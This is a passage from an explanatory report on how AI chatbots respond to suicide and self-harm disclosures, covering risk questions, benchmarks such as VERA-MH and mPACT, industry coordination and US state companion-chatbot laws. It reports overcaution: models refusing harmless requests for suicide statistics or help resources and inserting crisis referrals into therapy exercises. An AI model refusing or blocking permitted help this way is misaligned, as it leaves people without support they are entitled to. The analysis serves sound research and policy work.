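Bridging also hasn't been well tested. Spahn and colleagues describe a Dutch trial with 772 visitors to a suicide prevention website who had severe suicidal thoughts and little motivation to seek help. Some received a brief message addressing their reasons for not calling. Of those, 33.1% used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group. The message did make people say they were more likely to call later. A chatbot could explore someone's reasons in much more depth, so the trial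 doesn't rule out that bridging works, but developers shouldn't assume it does.

The evidence for warm handoffs comes from a setting very unlike a chatbot. The study that Saltz and Leibowicz cite measured whether patients at a paediatric clinic engaged with its on-site mental health services. To offer something similar, a chatbot company would need an arrangement with a crisis service or, as Freedenthal proposes, its own mental health professionals who could take over urgent conversations. Participants in Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop regarded the warm handoff as a core design problem that remains largely unsolved.

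### Should a chatbot ask about plans and grade risk?

Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to ask directly about risk and respond in proportion to the answer, as trained gatekeepers do. People don't always volunteer how serious their situation is. Someone who occasionally wishes to be dead needs a different reply from someone who intends to act tonight, and a chatbot that never asks may treat them alike.

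One argument against grading risk is that suicide is hard to predict, even for people trained to do it. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed young people in China whom a suicide prevention hotline had assessed as high-risk. Of the 1,656 callers the researchers reached for follow-up, 278 (16.8%) carried out a suicidal act within a year. The true share may be higher, because the callers they couldn't reach had more often reported high intent. That risk justifies serious support, but most of the callers assessed as high-risk didn't carry out a suicidal act within the year.

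A person's denial of suicidal thoughts can also be misleading. Freedenthal cites a study in which half of the people who died by suicide had denied having such thoughts within the previous week.

People with lived experience of suicidal thoughts object mainly to the emergency response that might follow the questions. An advisory board of people with this experience wrote UMass Chan Medical School's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026). The board wants chatbots to offer support and resources to anyone who shares suicidal thoughts, but it opposes sending police or an ambulance on an AI's judgement, because an AI can't accurately assess acute risk.

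Fear of the police or forced hospitalisation can also stop people from saying they are suicidal. Freedenthal quotes a woman who lost her partner to suicide and credits ChatGPT with saving her own life, partly because she could tell it openly that she was suicidal without anyone calling the police.

Developers can resolve much of this conflict by treating asking about risk, grading it and intervening as separate decisions. A chatbot can ask whether someone is in danger right now and make its reply more urgent without giving the person a score or telling anyone else. It should also explain what happens to the person's answer. One clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* tells all her patients that she must act if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. Users and professionals in the study also wanted chatbots to explain their limits early.

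Chatbots also differ in how they respond to the risk they find. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 97.3% of GPT-5.6 Luna's replies after a refusal advised users to put distance between themselves and anything they might use for self-harm, while Grok 4.7 never gave this advice.

### What should a chatbot do with an ambiguous question?

People who ask about suicide aren't always at risk, and refusing all their questions also does harm. In RAND's 2025 tests, as Saltz and Leibowicz recount, Gemini wouldn't say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, a refusal that prevents no obvious harm. ChatGPT withheld help by refusing to name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Statistics about the lethality of suicide attempts are different, because they could inform an attempt regardless of why the person asked.

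Students, clinicians and novelists have good reasons to discuss suicide, but a chatbot can't check whether a stated purpose is true. The Jed Foundation's rule forbids any role play or hypothetical that involves methods. A story could still portray despair without practical detail. The foundation wrote the rule with young people in mind, but the principle could work for adults too because it depends on what the reply contains rather than on whether the user is sincere.

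The rule doesn't settle what to do when the character in the story seems to be the user, but a clarifying question might. Both users and professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* wanted chatbots to ask what someone meant before refusing. A false answer would do limited damage if the chatbot withheld methods whatever the user said.

Adding a hotline to every painful conversation can also be a mistake, because distress isn't always a crisis. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) examined models in therapy exercises, including prolonged exposure, in which a patient revisits a traumatic memory to learn that the distress is survivable. Evaluators flagged 274 cases where a model inserted crisis resources inappropriately: 139 from Gemini, 83 from Qwen, 50 from GPT-OSS-20B and two from Sonnet. If the models faced similar exercises, Sonnet's result suggests that a model can learn to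 tell a crisis from planned therapeutic work.

A developer could reasonably respond that most people who describe trauma to a general-purpose chatbot aren't doing a supervised exercise, and that an unneeded referral does less harm than a missed crisis. The advisory board at UMass Chan suggests a permanent link or banner that users could see without having to mention suicide. This would let the chatbot's reply address what the person asked.

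Someone bereaved by suicide may ask why it happened, and an automatic crisis referral could seem like a refusal to listen. But the woman Freedenthal quotes was both grieving and suicidal. A chatbot should therefore answer the question about the loss and perhaps ask how the person is coping, without assuming that the questions come only from grief or that they signal an emergency.

**Lawful assisted dying.** Some jurisdictions allow assisted dying under strict conditions, and a terminally ill person there may want to know who is eligible or how to raise the subject with a doctor. Replying only with a crisis line would treat a lawful medical decision as an emergency. But a chatbot can't verify a diagnosis or the person's capacity to decide, and someone in a suicidal crisis might ask the same question. Explaining the law, directing the person to their doctor and withholding methods would respect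 both concerns. Developers have little evidence to guide them, since none of the model evaluations discussed above reports separate results for such questions.

### Can one response suit everyone?

Both sides of the hard-stop debate agree that age matters. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents and want stricter safeguards for younger children. The Jed Foundation opposes offering emotionally responsive chatbots to anyone under 18. It wants chatbots to guide a distressed teenager to a parent or, when home is unsafe, to another trusted adult.

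Experts disagree about how much a chatbot should discuss suicide with a teenager. According to Freedenthal, Altman wrote that OpenAI was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with under-18s, even in fiction. That appears stricter than the company's published Under-18 Principles. The argument for strictness is that teenagers may be more easily influenced and that chatbots have failed them before. But Freedenthal worries that making suicide a forbidden topic leaves people feeling rejected. A teenager who has never told anyone may be especially likely to feel rejected by a refusal.

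Professionals may also overlook things that matter to the people they want to protect. *Best practice for integrating digital interventions into clinical care* asked professionals and consumers (people with personal experience of care) to rate possible guidelines on digital tools for young people at risk of suicide. The two panels mostly agreed, but on each of the 14 items where they differed most, more consumers than professionals rated it important or essential. Most of these items concerned interactive tools such as forums and chatbots.

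Distrust of crisis services complicates a uniform response. One reader of Freedenthal's article said that relatives had called the police and that Gemini later offered only a hotline. Another found crisis lines impersonal. Online comments aren't a representative sample, but a standard referral offers little to people with these experiences. Nepal and colleagues also note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

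People who are willing to call a crisis line may still not find the service they need. Shastri reports that the US government cut 988's specialised line for LGBTQ+ youth in 2025, and that the health secretary said in April 2026 that work to restore it was under way.

Kaveladze and colleagues would let users explore other options, such as peer groups, telehealth counselling or specialist lines. These options need checking too. In one study that Spahn and colleagues reviewed, 35% of users of a moderated peer forum for suicidal people felt better afterwards, but 12% felt worse.

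The strongest argument for still urging human contact is that people who distrust services may already be isolated, and a chatbot that becomes their only confidant could isolate them further. A baseline could require "a suitable route to human help" instead of a particular hotline. That would serve these users better, but evaluators would find it harder to check than whether a response includes a phone number.

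### Which elements could go into a minimum?

*Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour* describes how professionals and people with lived experience rated possible actions for lay helpers, and how actions with substantial agreement were included in the guidelines. A similar rating exercise for chatbot responses would be more reliable than the sorting below, which is based on published arguments. Frances would prefer that suicidal people not use chatbots for help at all, but some will, and the chatbot has to reply.

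**Broadly accepted**

- Never encourage suicide or self-harm, or give practical help with it.
- Acknowledge the person's distress without judgement.
- Offer at least one route to human help after a clear disclosure.
- Be open about being an AI and about the limits of what it can do.

**Accepted with conditions**

- Keep talking after the referral, as long as the conversation continues to lead towards human support.
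- Ask about immediate safety, if the chatbot explains who may learn the answer.
- Help with coping or a safety plan, when the user is open to it.
- Make a warm handoff, if the user consents and a trained person is available.
- Discuss statistics, research, grief and, with adults, fiction, without giving information about methods.

**In dispute**

- Repeating a referral after the user declines it. Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.
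- Assigning the user a risk level and letting it determine the response.
- Contacting emergency services without the user's consent.
- Discussing suicide with teenagers in any depth, including through fiction.
- Offering a chatbot as continuing emotional support to someone who refuses all human help.

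## Have developers agreed on a common standard or a common test?

Developers had no common standard for responding to disclosures when several of them met in March 2026, and the nonprofit that brought them together was still working towards one afterwards. They haven't agreed on a common test either. Spring Health, Mpathic and OpenAI have each built one that other companies could adopt, but the three tests reward somewhat different things. Competing developers most visibly share HealthBench, a test OpenAI designed for health in general.

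### The Partnership on AI workshop

Partnership on AI, the nonprofit behind the primer by Saltz and Leibowicz, has led the most direct attempt at a joint approach. Its 145 partners in 19 countries include companies, universities, charities and media organisations. It can recommend practices to companies but can't make them comply, because it isn't a trade group or a regulator.

More than 50 people met at OpenAI's offices in New York on 5 and 6 March 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did the American Psychological Association (APA), Mental Health America, Crisis Text Line, Common Sense Media, Spring Health and people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz don't name Google, xAI or DeepSeek among the participants they thank, but they mention other organisations without listing them.

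Participants could use what they heard, but they couldn't attribute it to a person or organisation without consent. This rule probably made it easier for companies to talk about their failures. It also means outsiders can't tell which companies supported which ideas, or hold any of them to what they said.

Saltz and Leibowicz listed questions that the industry had not agreed on, and these cover most of what a shared baseline would have to settle. They include how to identify suicidal thoughts and self-injury, how to respond appropriately, when to escalate, and how to measure whether any of this works.

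The workshop did not settle these questions, but participants broadly agreed on what the field needed:

- **Common benchmarks.** They thought it insufficient for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics.
- **Collective best practices.** These would cover what a chatbot should do before and after a crisis as well as during one.
- **A neutral third party.** It could hold sensitive conversation data and let researchers use it, so that the data wouldn't sit inside any one company.
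- **Better warm handoffs.** Participants thought shared standards could move quickly here.
- **A central role for people with lived experience.** At-risk adolescents were one example.

In *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, published the week after the workshop, Partnership on AI said it would set up a continuing advisory group and map where companies' practices agree and differ. It also said it would share three to five best practices on which there was consensus, with guidance on how to implement and evaluate them.

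The mapping is the furthest along. The organisation's follow-up report on how AI companies handle suicide and self-harm, which draws partly on what company representatives said at the workshop, lists the six common types of response. The list should make it easier to compare companies, but it describes what they are trying and doesn't require any of them to do it.

The advisory group and the best practices had made less progress. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote in their primer, revised after the workshop, that Partnership on AI was still working toward the group and that detailed guidance was forthcoming. In the summary of the follow-up report, Partnership on AI repeats that the infrastructure for coordinated action does not yet exist and defers the open questions to the coming months.

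According to the summary, legal requirements also pose a problem for any common standard because they may contradict each other across jurisdictions or lack supporting evidence. If one country required a chatbot to alert someone and another prohibited it, a worldwide standard would have to leave that step unspecified.

Even successful guidance might leave large gaps. To make progress, the workshop's organisers focused on general-purpose chatbots from the leading developers, mostly on their use in English in the United States, and excluded products that other companies build on those developers' models. This is a sensible place to start because a few companies have most of the users. But the makers of many companion chatbots, and most operators that use a model through an API, would need separate guidance or would have to adopt the big developers' practices voluntarily.

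### Requests and commitments

Suicide prevention organisations have asked developers for much more than developers have jointly promised. The demands of the Jed Foundation and of the advisory board at UMass Chan Medical School, for example, would become commitments only if companies publicly accepted them. Outsiders could then hold a company to those commitments only if the company had specified what its chatbot would do.

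Companies have instead mostly formed separate partnerships with expert bodies. Saltz and Leibowicz mention OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing and Anthropic's partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. OpenAI announced a further collaboration in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (August 2026). The two organisations plan to produce resources for parents, clinicians and school psychologists, including advice on recognising when a young person relies too heavily on AI.

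OpenAI expects this work to address how AI can support young people in distress, and says it can help inform stronger safeguards over time. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't commit to changing how ChatGPT responds to disclosures. Other developers aren't part of the collaboration, so they would have no obligation to adopt any better response it leads to.

These partnerships may still make companies' chatbots more alike without a formal agreement, if the companies keep hearing similar advice from the same people. OpenAI says it works with more than 260 mental health experts, and some organisations advise several projects. The APA took part in the March workshop, works with OpenAI and contributed experts to Transluce's evaluation. Crisis Text Line also took part in the workshop and the evaluation. Even so, each company would decide how much of the advice to follow, and could change that decision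 without telling the others.

### Why a common label isn't a common response

The industry has made more progress on a shared vocabulary. MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared benchmarks for AI, maintains a taxonomy of hazards, a list of the kinds of harmful content an AI system might produce, which includes suicide and self-harm. Meta based the categories in Llama Guard 3, a version of its safety classifier, on this taxonomy, and gave suicide and self-harm the code S11.

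Llama Guard labels a message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, and gives a category code if it's unsafe. An operator can write software that triggers an action whenever S11, the code for suicide and self-harm, appears.

A shared category lets researchers compare two classifiers on the same kind of content, and lets an operator replace one with another without redesigning its whole product. But the category doesn't determine how an operator responds to flagged content. Using the same label, one operator might block the reply, another might add a hotline number, and a third might only keep a record, so a person in crisis would have a different experience with each.

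The category is also narrower than a response standard, because it covers only replies that encourage or enable self-harm. If someone writes that they want to die and the chatbot changes the subject, the reply does neither, so the classifier should let it through, although OpenAI's *Model Spec* counts it as a violation.

Companies also put self-harm under different headings. xAI classes it as a "Critical Harm", while Google includes it under "Dangerous Activities". The Frontier AI Auditing Framework, a 2026 proposal for independent audits of AI companies, places suicide under "emergent social harm". Unless the definitions under these headings match, one company's count of self-harm incidents can't safely be compared with another's.

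A single category can also hide the clinical difference between suicidal thoughts and non-suicidal self-injury. Saltz and Leibowicz note that current AI systems have difficulty telling the two apart, but they think detailed guidance should consider them separately. If a classifier uses one code for both, an operator can't use that code to distinguish them.

### VERA-MH

Developers could test chatbots in the same way even if they can't yet agree on what a chatbot should do. Spring Health, a mental health company, built VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) for this purpose. In its launch announcement, Spring Health said the benchmark would set a new industry standard.

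In the test, one language model plays a user with a set level of suicide risk and a set style of disclosing it, and talks with the chatbot being tested. A second model reads the conversation and scores the chatbot with a rubric. The code is open source, so anyone can inspect and run the test.

The rubric has five dimensions. Broadly, they cover whether the chatbot:

- notices possible suicide risk
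- asks the user about it
- guides the user to human care
- converses supportively
- keeps within appropriate limits for an AI

Clinicians, suicide prevention experts and AI developers designed the test together and revised it after a 60-day public comment period. They limited it to suicidal ideation so they could define a safe response more specifically. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot responds to someone who self-injures without wanting to die.

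In a validation study, the judge model's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of licensed clinicians using the same rubric (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings were also stable across different judge models. The clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well the conversations reflected the intended risk level and style of disclosure.

VERA-MH can therefore apply its rubric much as clinicians would, but it's less clear that a chatbot with a high score would respond as well to real people. The study also tested an earlier version of VERA-MH, so the current one needs its own validation.

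Spring Health has an interest in the result because it provides mental health care, and its test rewards chatbots for guiding users towards human care, among other things. Most clinicians also want chatbots to do this, so there is no particular reason to think the criterion is wrong. But a company that sells care isn't a neutral judge of how strongly a chatbot should recommend it. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) also publicised the weaknesses its test had found in chatbots.

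### mPACT

Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, for the suicide test in Mpathic's benchmark, mPACT, according to Axios. Mpathic then tested six major models. It built a separate test for eating disorders, in which the warning signs might look like an interest in dieting, discipline or fitness.

The main mPACT score combines how well a model detects, interprets and responds to risk. Mpathic separately measured how well models avoided doing harm. GeekWire reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score, and that evaluators thought it came closest to how a human clinician would respond. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but wasn't always proactive enough.

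If developers adopted mPACT as a common test, they would still have to agree on which score matters, because OpenAI could reasonably say that GPT-5.2 came first and Anthropic could reasonably say that Claude did.

Models did best on the suicide test. All of them did worse in conversations about eating disorders because they missed subtler signs, according to the press release carried by WBOC. A baseline based only on suicide tests could therefore make chatbots look better at recognising hidden risk than they are. Mpathic also has a commercial interest, since a benchmark that developers rely on would presumably bring it business.

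### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench in September 2026. OpenAI argues that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and scored replies by broad criteria fixed in advance. Its benchmark also includes everyday stress, difficult relationships and users worried about someone else.

DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a brief that the Chinese technology site labels as machine-generated, reports that MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria for scoring replies. It also reports that the contributing clinical experts came from 22 countries and that the simulated users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. If these figures are right, MentalHealthBench covers far more languages than most of the tests researchers have used on disclosures, but it averages only about four criteria per conversation, compared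 with 6 to 20 on DistressBench.

Because of the wider scope, a model's average score can rise even as its responses to emergencies get worse. If emergencies made up a fifth of the conversations, a model that improved by 10 points on everyday problems and got worse by 20 points on emergencies would still gain 4 points on average. Developers would need to report the emergency results separately for readers to tell whether a model meets a minimum standard for responding to disclosures.

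The benchmark is open, so other companies can use and criticise it. But OpenAI has an interest in its own models doing well on it. Even a developer that isn't trying to favour its own models will naturally write criteria that match its view of a good reply, and then train its models towards that view. A competitor with a different but defensible approach might therefore score lower.

The table compares the three tests.

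| | VERA-MH | mPACT | MentalHealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Builder** | Spring Health, which provides mental health care | Mpathic, which tests AI systems | OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT |
| **Scope** | Suicidal ideation | Suicide risk, with a separate test for eating disorders | Mental health conversations from everyday stress to emergencies |
| **Conversations** | A language model plays the user | Clinicians designed the role plays | Synthetic conversations in 19 languages |
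| **What earns a high score** | Noticing risk, asking about it, guiding the user to care, being supportive and respecting limits | Detecting, interpreting and responding to risk | Meeting weighted criteria developed with experts |
| **Who publishes scores** | Spring Health | Mpathic, for six models | OpenAI |

OpenAI has started to use MentalHealthBench in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has a section on it. OpenAI is the only developer known to report results on the benchmark, but others have had only about ten weeks to adopt it.

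### One reply under two rubrics

How a reply is rated can depend heavily on the rubric. For example, a user might mention over several messages that they have stopped seeing friends, have found a new home for their dog and think everyone would be better off without them. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, suggests rest and adds that a counsellor could help if things get worse.

A rubric might measure only whether a reply does harm, so a reply that doesn't encourage suicide or give dangerous information would receive full marks.

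Another rubric might work like a simplified version of mPACT, with up to two points for each ability:

| Ability | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Detecting the risk** | 1 of 2 | The chatbot noticed distress but not possible suicidal thoughts |
| **Interpreting it** | 0 of 2 | It didn't connect giving up the dog with feeling like a burden |
| **Responding to it** | 1 of 2 | It mentioned a counsellor, but only for later |
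| **Total** | 2 of 6 | |

The same reply scores 100% under one rubric and 33% under the other. It would probably also do badly on VERA-MH, because the chatbot never asked whether the user was thinking about suicide.

A better reply would gently ask that question and mention a crisis line the user could contact now. It could earn all six points on the second rubric, but on the first it could at best match the weaker reply's 100%. A developer that trained only against the first rubric would have no reason to prefer the better reply. The developer might even avoid it, because a conversation that goes into suicidal thoughts gives the model more chances to make a harmful mistake.

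Both rubrics have some use, because a model has to avoid harm whatever else it does, and simple rules about harm are easier for different companies to apply consistently. But chatbots that offer very little help could pass a common test that measured only harm.

### What rival developers report

Competing developers do report results on one test with mental health content, HealthBench. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have begun to present HealthBench in their documents as the core of their health testing. This makes it one of the most widely used tests of how models handle mental health conversations, although OpenAI didn't design it specifically for that purpose.

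The paper identifies 610 HealthBench conversations relevant to mental health, which clinicians reviewed, and compares 20 models on them. The leading models were statistically tied. They may be about equally good at these conversations, or the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them. The large differences on DistressBench and after a refused referral suggest the second explanation is at least partly right.

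The overall HealthBench score is even less informative about disclosures. The 610 mental health conversations make up about 12% of the benchmark's 5,000, and only some of them are likely to involve suicide or self-harm. If a model scored 10 points worse on all 610 and the same on the rest, its overall score would fall by only about 1.2 points, which most readers of a model report wouldn't notice.

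Developers could solve this with little effort by reporting the mental health subset separately, since the researchers have released it openly. Even then, HealthBench would only give companies a common measurement. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI can all publish a score without agreeing on a minimum score for releasing a model.

OpenAI also reports results from tests that simulate difficult users in longer mental health conversations. These appear alongside HealthBench in its October system card and its earlier one for GPT-5.6. Such tests may be closer to a real crisis than HealthBench is, but they are OpenAI's own, and the workshop participants wanted something more independent.

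Transluce's evaluation came closer to a common test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed legal agreements with the nonprofit, accepting outside testing on the same behaviours. Transluce published a template of the agreement with its results.

New tests keep appearing, which makes it harder for any of them to become the standard. Transluce called its August 2026 evaluation the "most expansive independent evaluation to date" of responses to mental health crises. The next month, *K-Bench* (2026) described itself as the most extensive comparison of high-risk mental health conversations. Its conversations run up to 20 turns and cover suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes in combination.

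*K-Bench* also reports that current models can perform "remarkably well" when risk emerges gradually, a more favourable result than Mpathic's or DistressBench's. Newer models may explain part of the difference. But a developer that can choose among so many tests can probably find one on which its chatbot looks good. *K-Bench* isn't entirely free of commercial interests either, since some of the people who developed it work for Kivira Health.

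### Do the tests predict real conversations?

Every test described so far relies mainly on conversations that someone wrote or simulated. In January 2026, researchers at Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for mental health support, examined how well published test sets reflect real use.

The researchers first repeated four published safety tests on a leading general-purpose model and on a chatbot built for mental health support. The tests covered suicide risk assessment, harmful content, how robust refusals are, and attempts to get around safeguards. The researchers then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with the mental health chatbot, which had several layers of protection for suicide and self-injury.

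The purpose-built chatbot did significantly better than the general-purpose model on the test sets. It also failed far more often on those tests than in the real conversations. The researchers concluded that companies should monitor safety continuously during use instead of relying on a fixed set of test questions.

Their conclusion is reasonable, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean the tests exaggerate the danger. Test sets consist largely of risky messages, while most real conversations contain no disclosure. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 5% of disclosures, and 2% of its conversations include one. It would fail 5% of the time on a test made up entirely of disclosures, but in only about 20 of 20,000 real conversations, or 0.1%. The second rate is 50 times lower even though the chatbot treats people in crisis the same way.

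A fairer comparison would count failures as a share of real disclosures, which requires finding the disclosures first. Those a detector misses are likely to be the indirect ones that chatbots also handle worst, so an audit can miss some of the failures that matter most.

Slingshot AI also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the kind of product it was assessing. The real conversations came only from the purpose-built chatbot. People who choose a mental health app may disclose suicidal thoughts more openly than people who begin by asking ChatGPT for help with their homework or job. The audit therefore can't establish how often a general-purpose chatbot fails its users.

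Some newer tests try to narrow the gap between simulated and real conversations. The *K-Bench* team compared its synthetic conversations directly with real ones between people and AI systems, and believes it is the first to validate a mental health benchmark this way. Transluce also drew on real conversations and released a dataset describing how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health.

Researchers can check whether simulated users resemble real ones only if the companies that hold real conversations cooperate, and those companies have good privacy reasons to limit access. The neutral third party that workshop participants proposed could help most here, because it could run the check across several companies' products without any developer having to give its users' disclosures to a competitor.

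## Which United States laws require a suicide protocol, and of whom?

Twelve American states have passed laws that require companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm disclosures. Only three of these laws, in New York, California and Hawaii, were in force in early December 2026. The other nine take effect in 2027.

Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* explains that the operator, meaning whoever makes a chatbot available to users, must comply regardless of which company built the underlying model. A small company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's API therefore can't leave the suicide protocol to OpenAI. It is harder to say whether OpenAI needs one for ChatGPT, because states define a covered chatbot differently.

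### Who has to comply

New York and Oregon define a companion by how it behaves. New York's rules are in Article 47 of its General Business Law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an "AI companion" is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences
- asking unprompted questions about emotions
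- keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires nearly the same three behaviours.

California and Washington define chatbots by what they can do, so a chatbot can meet either state's definition even if nobody designed it as a companion. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has similar wording but doesn't mention social needs.

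California's reference to social needs seems more likely to narrow the law's scope than to widen it, since it adds a condition that a chatbot must meet. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, thinks it may widen the scope, but is probably right that both laws could cover multipurpose tools such as tutors and assistants.

All four laws exempt some tools for work, but small differences in wording affect which tools qualify. New York exempts systems "primarily" designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California exempts bots that people use "only" for purposes like these, and Oregon exempts software that operates "solely" for them. An assistant that helps with spreadsheets but also keeps lonely users company might qualify in New York but not in California or Oregon. In Washington, even a bot with a purely business use loses the exemption if it sustains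 a relationship and its outputs are likely to elicit emotion. According to *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, a commentary from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, a company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily become subject to regulation.

Companies have a stake in these definitions. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the California Broadband & Video Association, an industry group, called the state's definition too broad and recommended New York's instead. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

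### The four laws compared

The California column describes SB 243 as enacted in 2025. A California law from September 2026 amends the section that contains the protocol duty.

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | Washington, HB 2225 | Oregon, SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered chatbot** | Designed to simulate a relationship through three behaviours | Human-like and capable of meeting social needs | Human-like and able to sustain a relationship | Designed to simulate a relationship through three behaviours |
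| **What to detect** | Suicidal ideation and self-harm, with "reasonable efforts" | Suicidal ideation, suicide and self-harm, with "evidence-based methods" for measuring ideation | Suicidal ideation and self-harm, including eating disorders, with "reasonable methods" | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent, with "evidence-based methods" |
| **Required response** | Referral to crisis services, such as 988 or a text line | Referral to crisis services, such as a hotline or text line | Referral to crisis resources, including a hotline or text line | Contact details and a link for 988 (or a youth line for under-25s), then "additional intervention" if the user continues |
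| **Content to prevent** | Not specified | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm content | Content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it | Content that encourages suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm |
| **Publication** | Not required | Protocol details online, and annual reports to the state from July 2027 | Protocol details and a yearly referral count, online and in the app | Protocol details online, and a yearly public report with a referral count |
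| **Who can enforce** | Attorney general | Injured people | Attorney general and injured people | Injured people |
| **Penalty or damages** | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, which a court may triple | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| **Effective date** | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

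Each state makes the protocol a condition of offering the chatbot, so the operator's duty begins before any user discloses anything. New York's *Section 1701* (2025), for example, makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol.

New York relies on its attorney general to enforce its law. *Section 1703* (2025) sends any penalties to the state's suicide prevention fund, and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms that individuals can't sue under the law. At the maximum rate, an operator that went 30 days without a protocol would owe $450,000, which could ruin a small operator but would have little effect on a large developer.

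California's SB 243, by contrast, names no agency to enforce it. Instead, anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" as a result of a violation can sue for damages, a court order to stop the violation, and reasonable legal fees. Someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts and received no referral might therefore have no claim unless they came to harm. They would also have to show that the harm resulted from the missing referral, which could be difficult because many people who receive a referral don't use it.

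Oregon's remedies are much the same. Neither state defines a "violation." If a chatbot failed to refer one user on ten occasions, a court might count one violation or ten, so the minimum award could be $1,000 or $10,000. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions Key Compliance Changes* (2026) warns that the undefined term could allow a separate claim for each instance.

Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can enforce the law, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains, and individuals can also sue. Morgan Lewis says that Washington has no statutory damages, which are fixed sums that don't depend on proving a loss. The enacted texts support this, although Gluck's comparison groups Washington with California as a state that has them. Oregon is the state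 that shares California's $1,000 minimum.

### Oregon dropped its duty to interrupt

Oregon's enacted law does not require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation about suicide, though some accounts suggest it does. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), for instance, lists "crisis referral interruptions" among the requirements.

The version of SB 1546 that the Oregon Legislative Assembly first considered would have required a protocol to "immediately interrupt" any conversation consisting of a user's suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2026) records that a House committee voted 8–0 in late February for an amendment that changed what the protocol must contain, but it doesn't give the committee's reasons.

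The enacted law instead requires the chatbot to provide "additional intervention" if a user continues to express suicidal or self-harm thoughts after receiving the referral. The operator must draw on clinical best practices and expertise to decide what form this takes.

This is closer to what most experts want, because a duty to interrupt would have pushed operators towards the hard stop. It also partly fills the gap Nepal and colleagues noted over refused referrals. But Oregon's second step applies only if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, so someone who declines to call and changes the subject might not trigger it. Gluck also points out that the law doesn't define "additional intervention". An operator could repeat the number, ask about the user's safety, help with a safety plan or arrange a warm handoff, and could probably find clinical support for any of these.

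Legislators also narrowed the bill's scope. In the original version, a chatbot counted as a companion if it had any one of four features, and one of those was generating output that can influence a person's behaviour, which practically any chatbot does.

A related California bill, AB 1988, included a "crisis interruption pause" but was inactive by August, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026).

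### What referral counts can show

California, Washington and Oregon all require operators to report how often their chatbots refer users to crisis services. In Washington, operators must publish the previous calendar year's number on their websites and in their apps. In Oregon, they must post their reports by 31 December each year. The original Oregon bill would have required operators to send the reports to the state health authority, which would have published a summary. The enacted law does not require anyone to collect the reports in one place.

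California does collect them. From 1 July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year on three things:

- how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year
- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation
- their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions"

The office will post data from the reports on its website. Operators may not include personal information about users.

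Read literally, the third item requires an operator to describe how it stops its chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts at all, even supportively. The law doesn't require such a ban, and legislators may have had only harmful replies in mind. But a cautious operator could take the wording as a reason to stop all discussion of the subject.

The referral counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose two operators each have 1,000 users who disclose suicidal thoughts and then refuse help ten times. If one operator's chatbot refers each user once and the other's repeats the referral after every refusal, the first operator would report about 1,000 referrals and the second about 11,000. The second would seem to be dealing with 11 times as many crises.

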